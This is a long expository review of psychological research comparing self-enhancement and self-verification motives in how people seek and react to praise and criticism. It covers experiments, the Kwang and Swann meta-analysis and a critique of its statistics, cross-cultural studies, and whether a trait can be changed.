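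The share of confirming reasons correlated strongly with the self-ratings (r = .72), but this does not show that people based their ratings on the reasons they had found, because most of the correlation comes from the difference between the positive and the negative traits. The correlation was only .27 among the 22 students who considered positive traits and .40 among the 22 who considered negative traits, and neither was statistically significant.

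In two further experiments, self-enhancement fell only when people looked for explanations rather than just imagining what they were like, thought about themselves rather than another person, and wrote their thoughts down. The third experiment suggested that explaining reduces self-enhancement by making people less certain of themselves. If so, people may self-enhance in ordinary reflection partly because they don't have to give reasons for what they believe about themselves.

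*When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* (Hixon and Swann, 1993), published in the same year as Sedikides's experiments, gave a more optimistic account of reflection. People who had time to think about themselves were especially likely to rate feedback as accurate when it confirmed their self-views, and to describe themselves as their friends described them. In one experiment, which Sedikides and colleagues recount, students with low self-esteem thought about what kind of person they were in terms of sociability, likeability and interestingness. They also weighed up two evaluations supposedly written by graduate students, and endorsed the critical one over the flattering one.

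These students had negative self-views, which were mostly absent from the 1993 task, and reflection led them to accept criticism. The two sets of findings are compatible. People with positive self-views may avoid searching questions about their faults, while people with negative self-views accept that an unflattering description fits. But Hixon and Swann's students were judging evaluations they had been given, and they may have found the critical one accurate without wanting to read it. Neither set of experiments shows what people with negative self-views would choose to ask themselves.

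### How private the reflection was

Sedikides and his colleagues liken the self-questioning task to private decisions, such as which personality test to download or which friend to consult. No evaluator was going to judge the participants, so their choices are hard to explain as an attempt to win approval, although the researchers did see what they chose. In the first of the 2007 experiments, the researchers tried to encourage frankness by telling students they could keep the pages they had written about themselves, but all of them left the pages behind.

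Sedikides and Gregg are confident that self-enhancement occurs in private, but they allow that people may always be comparing themselves with imagined others. They add that the actual presence of other people sometimes increases self-enhancement and sometimes reduces it. Results from solitary reflection therefore cannot be applied directly to situations where someone else gives the feedback.

Self-verification in particular may be weaker when people are alone. People seek it partly because they want a stable self-view and partly because others may otherwise expect too much of them, and the second reason hardly applies then. A student who asks herself only questions that reveal little about her faults may overrate herself, but this doesn't lead anyone else to expect too much of her.

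## Why can people enjoy praise they do not believe?

In 1975 the psychologist J. S. Shrauger proposed that people with negative self-views normally dislike hearing criticism even when they judge it to be accurate. Some of the experiments he reviewed favoured self-enhancement, while others favoured self-consistency, the older theory from which self-verification theory developed. Shrauger noticed that the outcome tended to depend on what the researchers had measured. People's beliefs about feedback, such as how well it described them, depended on whether it was consistent with their self-view, while their feelings, such as pleasure or disappointment, depended on whether it was favourable.

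If Shrauger is right, someone who thinks she is dull company will be pleased to hear that she is charming, even though she doesn't believe it. She will believe someone who tells her she is dull, but it will hurt her.

The studies that Shrauger cited had each measured beliefs or feelings, never both, so some other difference between the studies might have explained the pattern. Two teams tried to test his idea directly in the early 1980s, but Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, found problems with both tests. McFarlin and Blascovich had asked people what results they would prefer in future, rather than how feedback made them feel. Moreland and Sweeney had asked students about their marks in a midterm exam, and found that both beliefs and feelings depended on how favourable the mark was. But they had divided the students into two groups at the middle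 of the self-esteem scores. Since most students have fairly high self-esteem, many in the "low" group may have thought well of themselves and rejected a bad mark because it contradicted that view.

### A speech behind a mirror

Swann and colleagues recruited 106 students who had scored in the bottom or top fifth of a large sample on a questionnaire about social self-esteem, and later dropped five who became suspicious. Each student read aloud passages from Desmond Morris's book *The Naked Ape* in front of a one-way mirror. The experimenter said that an evaluator was watching from behind the soundproof glass and would form an impression from the student's appearance alone. Five minutes later she brought in a handwritten evaluation, which the researchers had prepared in advance. In the favourable version, the student seemed socially self-confident and probably felt at ease around people they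 did not know well. The unfavourable version was the reverse.

The students then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs and their mood, some starting with beliefs and others with mood. The belief questions covered the accuracy of the evaluation, the competence of the evaluator and how much anyone can learn by watching a person without hearing them. A checklist measured depression, hostility and anxiety. The students also said how much they liked the evaluator.

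| Average rating (possible range) | Positive self-view: favourable feedback | Positive self-view: unfavourable feedback | Negative self-view: favourable feedback | Negative self-view: unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the evaluation (5–45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 |
| Competence of the evaluator (4–36) | 26.29 | 12.11 | 18.19 | 22.47 |
| Value of the method (2–18) | 13.71 | 8.22 | 10.92 | 12.15 |
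| Mood (0–89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2–18) | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 |

Higher mood scores mean a better mood, although the original table labels them "overall negative affect".

Students with negative self-views thought the unfavourable evaluation was more accurate than the favourable one, and its writer more competent. Students with positive self-views thought the opposite, by a much wider margin. Swann and colleagues suggest that the margins differed because the negative group did not think very badly of themselves. Their average score on the self-esteem questionnaire was 46, only two points below the middle of the scale, while the positive group averaged 70. The unfavourable evaluation therefore contradicted the positive group's self-views more sharply than the favourable one contradicted the negative group's.

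Students in both groups, however, felt better after the favourable evaluation than after the unfavourable one. The gap in mood was smaller among students with negative self-views (8 points, compared with 12 in the other group), as self-verification would predict, but this difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with about 100 people could easily miss a modest effect.

The mood scores also leave it unclear whether anyone *enjoyed* praise they did not believe. Every student received an evaluation, so there was no neutral comparison group. Students with negative self-views may have felt better after the favourable evaluation than after the unfavourable one only because the unfavourable one hurt. Their ratings of how much they liked the evaluator are better evidence. They gave the person who praised them 12.92, well above the midpoint of 10 and almost the same as the confident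 students did, even though they doubted that the praise was accurate.

The accuracy ratings do not show that these students wanted their self-views confirmed. Observers who watched the speeches rated the students with positive self-views as more sociable and confident, and guessed better than chance who had high self-esteem, so the self-views had some basis. A student who has felt awkward among strangers for years has good reason to doubt an evaluator who calls her confident after watching her through a window as she read.

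### How separate are belief and feeling?

Swann and colleagues calculated how much of the systematic variance consistency and favourability each accounted for. Systematic variance is the variation in ratings associated with the factors in the experiment, excluding differences between people in the same condition. Consistency accounted for 88% of the systematic variance in accuracy ratings and 85% in competence ratings, while favourability accounted for 5% and 10%. But for liking, favourability accounted for 67% and consistency for 9%.

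The figures for belief probably understate the influence of favourability, because the groups were unequal in size. Of the 50 students in the accuracy analysis who received unfavourable feedback, 32 had negative self-views and so tended to believe it. If every student counts equally, the average accuracy rating is 26.0 for favourable feedback and 22.5 for unfavourable feedback. If the four groups count equally, the averages are 26.5 and 19.9, which is nearly twice the gap. Consistency was still clearly the stronger influence on belief, though favourability mattered too. The paper's F statistics for accuracy, which compare each effect with the variation among people in the same condition, are 75.28 for consistency and 17.85 for favourability, a ratio of about four to one.

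The researchers also used factor analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together. All the measures of belief fell into one group and all the measures of mood into another, and the two underlying factors correlated only weakly (0.24, ignoring the sign). Liking for the evaluator was linked to both factors, with loadings (the strength of each link) of 0.49 on belief and 0.34 on mood. This makes sense, since people can like an evaluator for being perceptive or for making them feel good.

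Swann and colleagues found this separation between beliefs and moods striking because students had reported both on questionnaires, which tends to make answers more alike. However, the mood scores all came from one checklist, while most of the belief questions concerned the evaluation and its writer. Some of the separation may therefore come from differences between the questionnaires rather than from two independent mental systems.

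The order of the questionnaires affected mood but not belief. Students who reported their mood first scored 65.16 after favourable feedback and 50.48 after unfavourable feedback, a gap of almost 15 points. Among those who answered the questions about belief first, the gap was 5 points and not significant. Swann and colleagues considered whether those questions had made students notice a conflict between what they felt and what they believed. But the effect on mood also faded among students with positive self-views, who had no such conflict. The feelings may have worn off by the time students reported their mood, because the feedback was only a few sentences from a stranger.

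### A fast reaction and a slower comparison

Shrauger had not explained why beliefs and feelings should follow different rules. Swann and colleagues suggested that they come from two partly independent systems. The affective system detects threats quickly, so it makes only rough distinctions, such as whether something is favourable or unfavourable. The cognitive system assesses whether something is true, which takes longer because a person has to classify the evaluation, recall what she knows about herself and compare the two. On this account, she can enjoy praise she does not believe because the pleasure requires only that she classify it as favourable.

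A person with a negative self-view who receives criticism is caught in what the paper's title calls a crossfire, because she accepts the criticism but feels bad about it. Swann and colleagues suggest that thoughts often override feelings in the end, since people can change how they feel by reinterpreting events. In their example, a flight attendant becomes less angry with a drunk passenger by imagining that he is grieving for his wife. But they warn that people who persuade themselves that criticism is desirable because it is trustworthy may choose partners who keep criticising them, and become more depressed as a result.

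If people need time and attention to compare feedback with their self-view, as the two-system account holds, those who lack either should choose whatever is favourable. Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in 1990 by having people choose between meeting an evaluator who had judged them favourably and one who had judged them unfavourably. Ashokkumar and Swann (2020) report in *The Saboteur Within* that people who had to choose quickly picked the favourable evaluator whatever their self-view. With time to think, those with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one. In another version, participants rehearsed a phone number while they chose, and again even people with negative self-views picked the favourable evaluator.

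These experiments are stronger evidence for self-verification than the accuracy ratings, because people chose whom to meet instead of only judging who was right. The results are also hard to explain by confusion. If people had been too rushed or distracted to take in the evaluations, they should have chosen at random, but they consistently chose the favourable evaluator, so they must have understood which one that was.

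In a study published in 1992, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler asked people to think aloud while making the same kind of choice. Some people with negative self-views were attracted to the favourable evaluator at first and then changed their minds. One liked the favourable evaluation but said, "I am not sure that it is, ah, correct", and added that the other evaluator seemed to know them better. This resembles the sequence the two-system account predicts, although people may also mention accuracy because it sounds like a good justification for their choice.

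Swann and Schroeder (1995), in *The Search for Beauty and Truth*, later developed the idea into a model with successive phases. In the first phase, merely recognising something as an evaluation inclines people to embrace it if it is favourable, with very little thought.

### When beliefs are fast too

On the two-system account, speed matters more than the difference between beliefs and feelings, so people who must judge quickly whether an evaluation is accurate should also favour praise. Hixon and Swann tested this with 46 women from the top and bottom fifths in social self-esteem. The women had either 10 or 45 seconds to read two evaluations of themselves, then rated each one's accuracy from −5 to +5.

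| Women with negative self-views | After 10 seconds | After 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the favourable evaluation | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| Accuracy of the unfavourable evaluation | −0.91 | 1.17 |

After 10 seconds, the women with negative self-views thought the favourable evaluation was much more accurate than the unfavourable one. After 45 seconds, they no longer reliably rated either as more accurate. The extra time made the criticism more believable without making the praise less so. Women with positive self-views thought the favourable evaluation was more accurate in both conditions.

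Shrauger's rule that beliefs follow consistency therefore seems to hold only when people have time to consult their self-views. Even then, the women with negative self-views did not clearly endorse the criticism. The criticism was mild, with an average score of 5 out of 10, and they may have seen little difference between it and an ordinary compliment.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that more thinking does not always lead to more self-verification. Forty men with negative self-views had 10 seconds, 45 seconds or three minutes to read two evaluations, and then rated how much they would like to chat with each of the students who had supposedly written them. On a 10-point scale, they preferred the favourable evaluator by 1.46 points after 10 seconds, by only 0.15 after 45 seconds, and by 1.64 after three minutes. Hixon and Swann had predicted this, reasoning that with enough time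 the men would realise that a chat of 15 to 20 minutes had few consequences, so it hardly mattered whether the other student saw them accurately.

The evidence for this curve is modest. Each group had only 13 or 14 men, and the difference between 10 and 45 seconds fell just short of significance. In a companion study in which the choice had moderate consequences, longer reflection made people lean more towards the unfavourable evaluator, but again not reliably. Still, the experiment makes it hard to claim that people simply self-verify once they have thought things over.

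### Feedback on a test

The feedback in these experiments concerned people's social qualities, and evaluators had little evidence to go on. In *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995) instead gave 172 people positive or negative feedback on an anagram test. Like Shrauger, they proposed that feelings would mainly follow self-enhancement and that judgments of accuracy would mainly follow consistency. But they treated people's later opinions of their own performance as a separate kind of belief, which they expected to reflect both consistency and the feedback.

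The results mostly supported them. People felt better after positive feedback than after negative feedback. Those with high self-esteem thought positive feedback was more accurate and took more responsibility for it, while those with low self-esteem did the same with negative feedback. However, people evaluated themselves and predicted their future performance more favorably if they had high self-esteem, and also if they had received positive feedback.

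Jussim and colleagues interpret the effect of feedback on these ratings as evidence of a concern for accuracy. People who doubt a result can still learn something from it. Someone with low self-esteem might think that a good anagram result overstates her ability, but still expect to do a little better next time than she would after a bad one. However, wishful thinking could also make people raise their expectations after good news. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether people changed their expectations as much after bad news as after equally informative good news.

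### Feelings that people do not report

All of these experiments relied on self-reported feelings. *Consistency Over Flattery* (Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, 2013) argues that such reports may exaggerate how much feelings depend on whether feedback is favourable. People may say what they think they ought to feel, since success is supposed to make everyone happy, or they may not be fully aware of their reactions. Ayduk and colleagues thought the reliance on self-reports might explain why Kwang and Swann's review had found self-verification in beliefs but not in feelings.

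Students at Berkeley and Harvard took part in a simulated job interview. Thirty seconds into a five-minute speech, two interviewers began either to smile and nod or to frown and shake their heads. A minute later they interrupted with scripted praise or criticism, and they kept the same manner during the questions that followed. All the students reported their feelings and wore a blood pressure monitor. At Berkeley, two people who did not know what feedback the students had received also watched silent videos and rated how positive or negative each student looked. At Harvard, students had ten minutes after the interview to make a collage from pieces of felt and paper, and six professional artists rated how creative it was.

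Students who received criticism reported feeling worse than those who received praise, by about half a standard deviation, and self-esteem made no difference to the size of this effect. On all the other measures, the effect of feedback depended on self-esteem. After criticism, students with higher self-esteem had a larger rise in blood pressure and looked more negative than students with lower self-esteem. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise.

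The interactions are evidence of self-verification by Kwang and Swann's criterion, but they do not show that students with low self-esteem were generally more comfortable with criticism. Their blood pressure rose more after praise than after criticism, but the difference was only marginally significant, and they looked about equally negative after both. Ashokkumar and Swann describe these results more strongly, writing that praise left people with negative self-views feeling "threatened" and that criticism left them "galvanized". For the most part, students with low self-esteem differed less in their reactions to praise and criticism than students with high self-esteem did.

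The people with "low" self-esteem may also not have had negative self-views. Average self-esteem was 5.21 at Berkeley and 4.77 at Harvard on a scale from 1 to 6. Ayduk and colleagues estimated the reactions of people with "low" self-esteem at one standard deviation below these averages, or about 4.3 and 3.9. Both scores are above the middle of the scale.

It is also unclear whether blood pressure reveals hidden feelings. Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that it responds to how people think about a situation as well as to emotion, and that people with low self-esteem may look less pleased by praise because they do not find it credible. The blood pressure result came from the question period, several minutes after the feedback began. During the speech, the same interaction was weaker and not significant. By the question period, students had had plenty of time to compare the interviewers' opinions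 of them with their own. Ayduk and colleagues argue that indirect measures can show self-verification occurring quickly, but reactions after several minutes do not contradict a theory about what people do in the first ten seconds.

The creativity result is harder to explain as a difference in how people report their feelings, because the collages were a separate task. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that people tire from reconciling inconsistent feedback with their self-view, which leaves them less energy for other work. They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from only 68 students.

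Even the feelings people report are not always better after more favourable feedback. Ashokkumar and Swann describe 2005 work by Joanne Wood and colleagues in which people with low self-esteem reported anxiety after a success, apparently because it surprised them. Kwang and Swann left this work out of their main analysis because nobody in it received negative feedback, so it can't show whether failure would have felt worse. But it does suggest that good news can be unsettling as well as pleasant.

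How people think about a compliment also seems to matter. In 2017 David Kille and three colleagues studied compliments from romantic partners. People with negative self-views tended to discount the compliments, saying that these did not match how they saw themselves. But those who thought about a compliment concretely, as something their partner had said on a particular occasion, enjoyed it as much as people with high self-esteem did. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that they could take in the compliment without comparing it with their general opinion of themselves.

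## Which motive is strongest across all the studies?

Under Shrauger's rule, people feel better about favourable feedback but are more likely to believe feedback that matches their self-view. The evidence comes from many small experiments that do not all agree. Kwang and Swann pooled them in a meta-analysis to test the claim that self-enhancement is the dominant motive and that even people with negative self-views will embrace praise. They concluded that neither motive dominates. Self-enhancement had a larger effect on feelings, and self-verification on beliefs. Their effects on feedback seeking were almost equal, but the relative size depended on how researchers had measured that behaviour.

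### How Kwang and Swann compared the motives

Kwang and Swann searched databases and earlier reviews, and asked researchers for work they might have missed. They kept only studies that had measured participants' self-views, because otherwise they could not tell whether feedback matched those views.

For each remaining study, they calculated one r for self-enhancement, from the overall preference for favourable feedback, and another for self-verification, from how much stronger this preference was among people with positive self-views. They then averaged the results, weighting each study by its number of participants.

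| What researchers measured | Studies | People | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about feedback | 38 | 3,974 | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | 4,112 | .29 | .13 |
| Feedback seeking (all) | 19 | 1,624 | .22 | .25 |
| Feedback seeking: rating how much one wants feedback | 8 | 552 | .41 | .27 |
| Feedback seeking: choosing which feedback to see | 6 | 491 | .18 (probably .11) | .32 |
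| Feedback seeking: choosing whom to meet | 5 | 581 | .13 | .17 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | .05 | .19 |

"Beliefs" here includes whether people think feedback is accurate, whether they take credit for success, how much attention they pay to feedback and how well they remember it. "Feelings" includes attraction to the evaluator, for which the two motives were practically equal (.34 and .35). The advantage for self-enhancement comes from moods and satisfaction with the feedback.

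Most of these effects are modest. The .30 for self-verification in beliefs corresponds to about 9% of the variation in people's responses, and the .18 for self-enhancement to about 3%.

Kwang and Swann left out self-assessment because they found far fewer studies of it, so their results can only show whether self-enhancement or self-verification is stronger. This omission matters most for feedback seeking, because a person who chooses criticism because she thinks it is accurate may be acting on self-assessment.

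### Wanting praise and choosing criticism

Overall, self-enhancement and self-verification had nearly equal effects on feedback seeking. Self-enhancement had the larger effect when researchers asked people to rate how much they wanted to read each evaluation, but self-verification had the larger effect when people had to choose which feedback to see.

The gap for choices is probably wider than Kwang and Swann report. They give .11 for self-enhancement before excluding any studies and .18 afterwards, but they excluded none of the six studies of feedback choice, so the two figures should be the same. The results they list for those six studies average .11, and their test of the difference also implies .11.

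Gregg (2009) argues in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?* that people with negative self-views choose criticism without wanting it, which could explain the split. His example is a duckling who believes he is ugly and longs to be a swan. He would love to believe a duckling who thinks he is beautiful, but he is sure she is wrong, so he has no reason to consult her rather than one who thinks he is ugly. On this view, ratings reflect what people would like to hear, while choices reflect whom they find credible. The experiments in *Says Who?* tested a similar idea with 342 adults by attributing feedback to either a student or an experienced psychologist. The results were consistent with the view that people prefer feedback that fits their self-view because they think it is more accurate.

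However, Gregg also describes a study in which choices and ratings agreed. Depressed people mostly chose to read an unfavourable assessment of their personality over a favourable one, and the same people said that they wanted to read it more. The split in the meta-analysis comes mainly from comparing different studies, which also differed in other ways.

The two sets of studies also differ in who ran them. Swann and his collaborators ran five of the six studies of feedback choice. The sixth, the one experiment by Sedikides that measured self-views, supplies the entire self-enhancement effect. Without it, the averages are −.02 for self-enhancement and .28 for self-verification. Swann's group also ran three of the eight rating studies, and the listed effect of self-enhancement is zero in all three. In the five by other researchers, it ranges from .32 to .90. The highest value comes from a study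 of 76 people by Silvera and Seger. Without that study, self-enhancement barely leads self-verification in the ratings, with averages of .33 and .28. Differences between laboratories could therefore explain part of the apparent difference between wanting feedback and choosing it.

A later experiment found neither self-enhancement nor self-verification stronger among people with low self-esteem. In *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback*, Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues (2018) gave people positive social feedback and then asked what more they would like to hear. Those with lower self-esteem wanted positive and negative feedback equally, as one would expect if the two motives were about equally strong and pulled in opposite directions.

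### When criticism might mean rejection

People with negative self-views seem to stop preferring criticism if the critic is likely to reject them. In an experiment that Rudich and Vallacher published in 1999, 50 people chose between a favourable evaluator and an unfavourable one who seemed likely to reject them. The effect of self-enhancement was .60 and that of self-verification was −.62. The minus sign means that people with negative self-views leaned towards the favourable evaluator more than people with positive self-views did.

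Kwang and Swann kept this study out of their averages because it combined criticism with rejection, but they used the risk of rejection to sort the research on couples. They reasoned that people need lasting relationships to have their self-views confirmed and also want closeness for its own sake, so criticism from someone who may leave threatens both. They classed the risk as high in studies of dating couples, in studies of a partner's overall worth, and in studies of married people's opinions of qualities that matter to the marriage, such as warmth. They classed it as low in other studies of marriage, such as those on intelligence or athletic ability. Relationships in the high-risk group were better when people's partners thought highly of them, while those in the low-risk group were better when people's partners saw them as they saw themselves.

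These studies differ in more than the risk of rejection. Some concern dating and others marriage, and the outcomes range from satisfaction to divorce. Two samples of couples studied by Neff and Karney allow a fairer comparison because they appear in both groups. When the researchers related divorce to spouses' views of each other's overall worth, the effects of self-verification were .03 and −.06. For views of specific traits, they were .14 and .17. This supports the idea that people want their particular weaknesses recognized accurately but don't want confirmation that they are worthless. However, the effects of self-enhancement were tiny for both kinds of view (.03 to .08), so it did not become the dominant motive when the risk of rejection was higher.

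The high-risk group's positive average for self-verification depends on one study. In Katz and Beach's study of commitment in dating, self-verification had an effect of .88, its largest in the meta-analysis. Without that study, the group's average would be about −.04 instead of .08.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies of real couples. A partner's high opinion may make someone happier in a relationship, but people in happy relationships may also come to think better of their partners. Intimate spouses may agree about each other's faults because they know each other well. Rudich and Vallacher's experiment is better evidence that rejection matters, though it is small.

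### Checking the calculations

Kwang and Swann used the t statistic to test whether the differences between the motives were larger than chance would produce. A value above about 2 is usually significant. They report values of 17 for beliefs, 39 for feelings and 282 for satisfaction in dating relationships, though the last value comes from only two studies.

The values are so large because Kwang and Swann counted participants as the observations, although they were measuring how much the difference between the motives varied from study to study. If two schools differ in their exam results, having a thousand pupils in each does not turn them into two thousand schools. Counting each study once gives roughly the following values of t:

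| Comparison | Stronger motive | Approximate t |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Self-verification | 2.8 |
| Feelings | Self-enhancement | 3.0 |
| Feedback seeking (all) | Self-verification | 0.5 |
| Rating how much one wants feedback | Self-enhancement | 1.4 |
| Choosing which feedback to see | Self-verification | 2.8 |
| Relationships, high risk of rejection | Self-enhancement | 2.7 |
| Relationships, low risk of rejection | Self-verification | 4.0 |

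Most of the conclusions still hold, though with much less certainty than Kwang and Swann suggest. The exceptions are the claims that self-verification is stronger in feedback seeking as a whole and that self-enhancement is stronger in ratings.

Kwang and Swann's claim about perceived accuracy seems to be a mistake. They write that self-enhancement had a significantly greater effect than self-verification on how accurate people thought feedback was, but the averages they give are .31 for self-enhancement and .33 for self-verification. Before they excluded four of the studies, the averages were .27 and .20. The number of people in the test matches that earlier set, so they apparently ran the test before the exclusions and did not update it.

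Kwang and Swann decided on these exclusions after a first round of analysis, which could have allowed them to favour one theory. But they published the results both ways, and the same motive leads in most comparisons. The exceptions are perceived accuracy and choosing whom to meet. For choosing whom to meet, self-enhancement led by .17 to .10 before they excluded Rudich and Vallacher's experiment on rejection, and self-verification led by .17 to .13 afterwards. In relationships with a low risk of rejection, self-verification led both times, but its lead grew from .17 against .15 to .19 against .05. Nearly all of this change comes from one study of 265 people with a self-enhancement effect of .65. Kwang and Swann dropped it because it measured whether people *thought* their spouses saw them as they saw themselves, not whether the spouses did.

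They may also have applied one of their rules unevenly. They rejected an experiment that compared people's view of their social skills with feedback on a spatial task, because the self-view and the feedback concerned different things. But they kept the anagram experiment by Jussim, Yen and Aiello, which had the same mismatch between self-esteem and feedback.

Another problem is how Kwang and Swann treated weak effects. Their tables contain many values of exactly zero, and at least one is wrong. In the 1987 experiment with the mirror, self-verification had a small, nonsignificant effect on mood, but they list it as .00. If they did this whenever an effect was not significant, they made the weaker motive look even weaker. In their table on feelings, self-verification has eight zeros and self-enhancement has one. In their table on feedback seeking, it is the other way round.

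The sizes of the two effects also depend on the design of the experiment. Researchers who recruit only people with very high or very low self-esteem will find more self-verification than those who study an ordinary group. More extreme praise and criticism will tend to increase self-enhancement. A difference of a few hundredths between the two effect sizes is therefore little evidence that one motive is stronger.

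No later meta-analysis seems to have repeated the comparison. In *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing*, Zyberaj (2026) pools research on the related question of how employees deal with feedback from their supervisors.

### The 70% problem

Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. Suppose 100 people from such a sample care only about confirming their self-views, and each chooses between praise and criticism. The 70 with positive self-views will choose praise and the other 30 criticism. A researcher who has not measured self-views may conclude from the large majority choosing praise that people self-enhance, although nobody in the group was trying to.

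Dozens of studies that psychologists cite as evidence of self-enhancement have this weakness. They aren't evidence of self-verification either, since most people in a group of self-enhancers might also choose praise. The same problem can affect studies in the meta-analysis. If most people in a sample of couples think well of themselves, a partner's high opinion will both flatter the average person and confirm their self-view, so some of the .31 for self-enhancement in high-risk relationships may reflect self-verification.

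Supporters of self-enhancement can ask why so many people have positive self-views. Sedikides and Gregg describe research in which hospitalized drivers who had caused accidents still thought they were no worse than other drivers. In another study, people remembered their test scores as higher than they were, and the error grew with time. Self-verification can explain why people keep a flattering self-view, but not why it was more flattering than the evidence to begin with. Some of the excess may come from upbringing or other people's politeness.

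### Praise and criticism in other cultures

Those who see self-enhancement as fundamental often argue that it is universal. In *Socio-cultural influences on self-evaluation*, Gaertner and Sedikides argue that people everywhere need to value themselves positively, and that culture shapes how they do it. Sedikides and Gregg acknowledge that people in East Asia describe themselves more negatively than Westerners do, but add that people in both regions rate themselves above average on the qualities they consider important, and that average self-esteem is above the scale's midpoint in every culture studied. Kwang and Swann reply that much of this research did not measure self-views, so the 70% problem applies to it too.

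The first experiment in *Do people want to be flattered or understood?* (Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2013) was run online with 108 Americans and 108 Indians, who rated their own sociability. They then imagined that acquaintances, employers or friends had written the two evaluations from the 1987 experiment about them, and rated how accurate each was. In both countries, accuracy ratings depended on whether an evaluation matched the participant's self-view, though more strongly in the United States. The Indians also rated the favourable evaluation as more accurate overall, while the Americans did not.

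The second experiment used 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students from the top and bottom quarters for sociability, who believed that other students had evaluated them. Self-views mattered about equally in both countries. This time the Americans had a stronger overall tendency to believe praise, and even those with negative self-views thought the favourable evaluation was more accurate. Seih and colleagues suggest that the numerical scores in this experiment were more threatening than the vaguer written comments in the first.

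The two experiments gave consistent results on self-verification but not on which culture prefers praise more strongly. Their evidence for self-verification comes only from judgments of accuracy, a kind of response in which Kwang and Swann had already found the motive to be strong. People in any culture who know themselves reasonably well should find some descriptions more accurate than others, whether or not they would seek out the accurate ones.

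### Could self-enhancement explain the other motives?

Sedikides and Gregg call self-enhancement a "cornerstone of human psychology" but decline to take a position on whether it comes first, because such questions are so hard to settle. Kwang and Swann nevertheless cite them for the view that self-enhancement routinely overrides self-verification. In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection*, Alicke and Sedikides (2009) also argue that self-enhancement is pervasive, but that reality limits how favourably people can see themselves.

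Sedikides and Gregg's best argument for putting self-enhancement first is that people can pursue it indirectly. A person may want honest feedback now only so that she can improve and have better reasons to think well of herself later. Sedikides and Gregg call this tactical self-enhancement.

If people can self-enhance by seeking criticism now in order to feel better later, almost any choice could count as self-enhancement. Sedikides and Gregg even suggest that if East Asians never openly self-enhanced, they might be doing so tactically all the time. The idea is testable only if it predicts when people will not want criticism. Someone who seeks criticism to feel better later should lose interest if she can't do anything about the fault, whereas someone who wants the truth for its own sake, or wants her self-view confirmed, should still want to hear it.

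## What decides which motive takes over?

People have a reason to hear about a fault they believe they can correct, but hearing about one they think is permanent may only upset them. David Dunning, a social psychologist, tested this idea in 1995 by studying how a trait's modifiability and importance affect the information people seek about themselves. Other researchers have studied people's certainty about their self-views and what happens when people can choose the topic of the feedback.

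### When bad news is useful

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she speaks badly in public. Hearing that she speaks well would be worth 2 points to her, and hearing that she speaks badly would be worth −3 (these values are invented). If she cannot improve, a test of her speaking is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5, so she is better off not knowing. Now suppose that a course would fix the fault, that fixing it is worth 4 points to her, and that she would take the course only after bad news. Bad news is then worth −3 + 4, or 1, and the test is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, so she is better off taking the test.

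This argument assumes that she has no other use for knowledge of a fixed trait. But Trope argued that people want accurate self-knowledge because it helps them choose suitable tasks, and that reason applies to fixed abilities too. If the woman is choosing between teaching and accountancy, she should want to know how well she speaks even if she cannot improve.

Dunning varied whether participants believed that people could change their integrative orientation, an unfamiliar ability that Trope and Brickman had also used. According to Dauenheimer and colleagues' summary, participants who thought the ability could change sought information as self-assessment predicts. Those who thought it was both fixed and important looked mainly for good news, as self-enhancement predicts. Because Dunning manipulated beliefs about whether the ability could change, pre-existing differences between optimists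 and pessimists are unlikely to explain the result.

### Feelings, beliefs and choices about assertiveness

In their own experiment on assertiveness, Dauenheimer and colleagues measured modifiability instead of manipulating it. Students rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far they could change their assertiveness. The researchers compared those who answered 7 to 10 with a "fixed" group who answered 0 to 5, which included people at the middle of the scale.

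| Average rating | Assertiveness seems fixed | Assertiveness seems changeable |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after favourable feedback | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Mood after unfavourable feedback | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Assertive students: accuracy of favourable feedback | 5.78 | about 5.8 |
| Assertive students: accuracy of unfavourable feedback | 1.92 | about 2.1 |
| Unassertive students: accuracy of favourable feedback | 3.03 | about 4.5 |
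| Unassertive students: accuracy of unfavourable feedback | 4.25 | about 3.6 |
| Interest in a further test with feedback | 4.86 | 5.82 |
| Interest in a further test without feedback | 4.71 | 4.48 |

The mood score is positive feelings minus negative ones, and the other ratings run from 1 to 7. The approximate figures are calculated from the averages for all assertive and all unassertive students.

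Criticism hurt students less if they thought they could change, but praise pleased them equally whether or not they thought so. Students who thought they could change also clearly preferred the test with feedback, while the others had no significant preference. Both results support the idea that bad news about a changeable trait is more useful and less painful than bad news about a fixed one.

The students' interest in feedback hardly depended on whether they had just been criticized or praised. Among assertive students who thought they could change, the preference for the test with feedback was 1.50 points after criticism and 1.56 after praise. Someone looking only for good news should have been much less interested after criticism. Students who wanted the truth should have preferred the test with feedback because it was the only one that the experimenters described as fully validated, but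 students who wanted to become more assertive would have chosen it too.

Students who thought their assertiveness was fixed were close to indifferent, preferring the test with feedback by about 0.06 points after criticism and 0.26 after praise. Dunning's self-enhancers behaved differently, but they also considered the ability important. Dauenheimer and colleagues did not ask their students how important assertiveness was to them.

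Unassertive students who thought the trait was fixed rated criticism as more accurate than praise, but those who thought they could change rated praise as more accurate. Dauenheimer and colleagues conclude that self-verification drives beliefs about fixed traits and self-enhancement drives beliefs about changeable ones.

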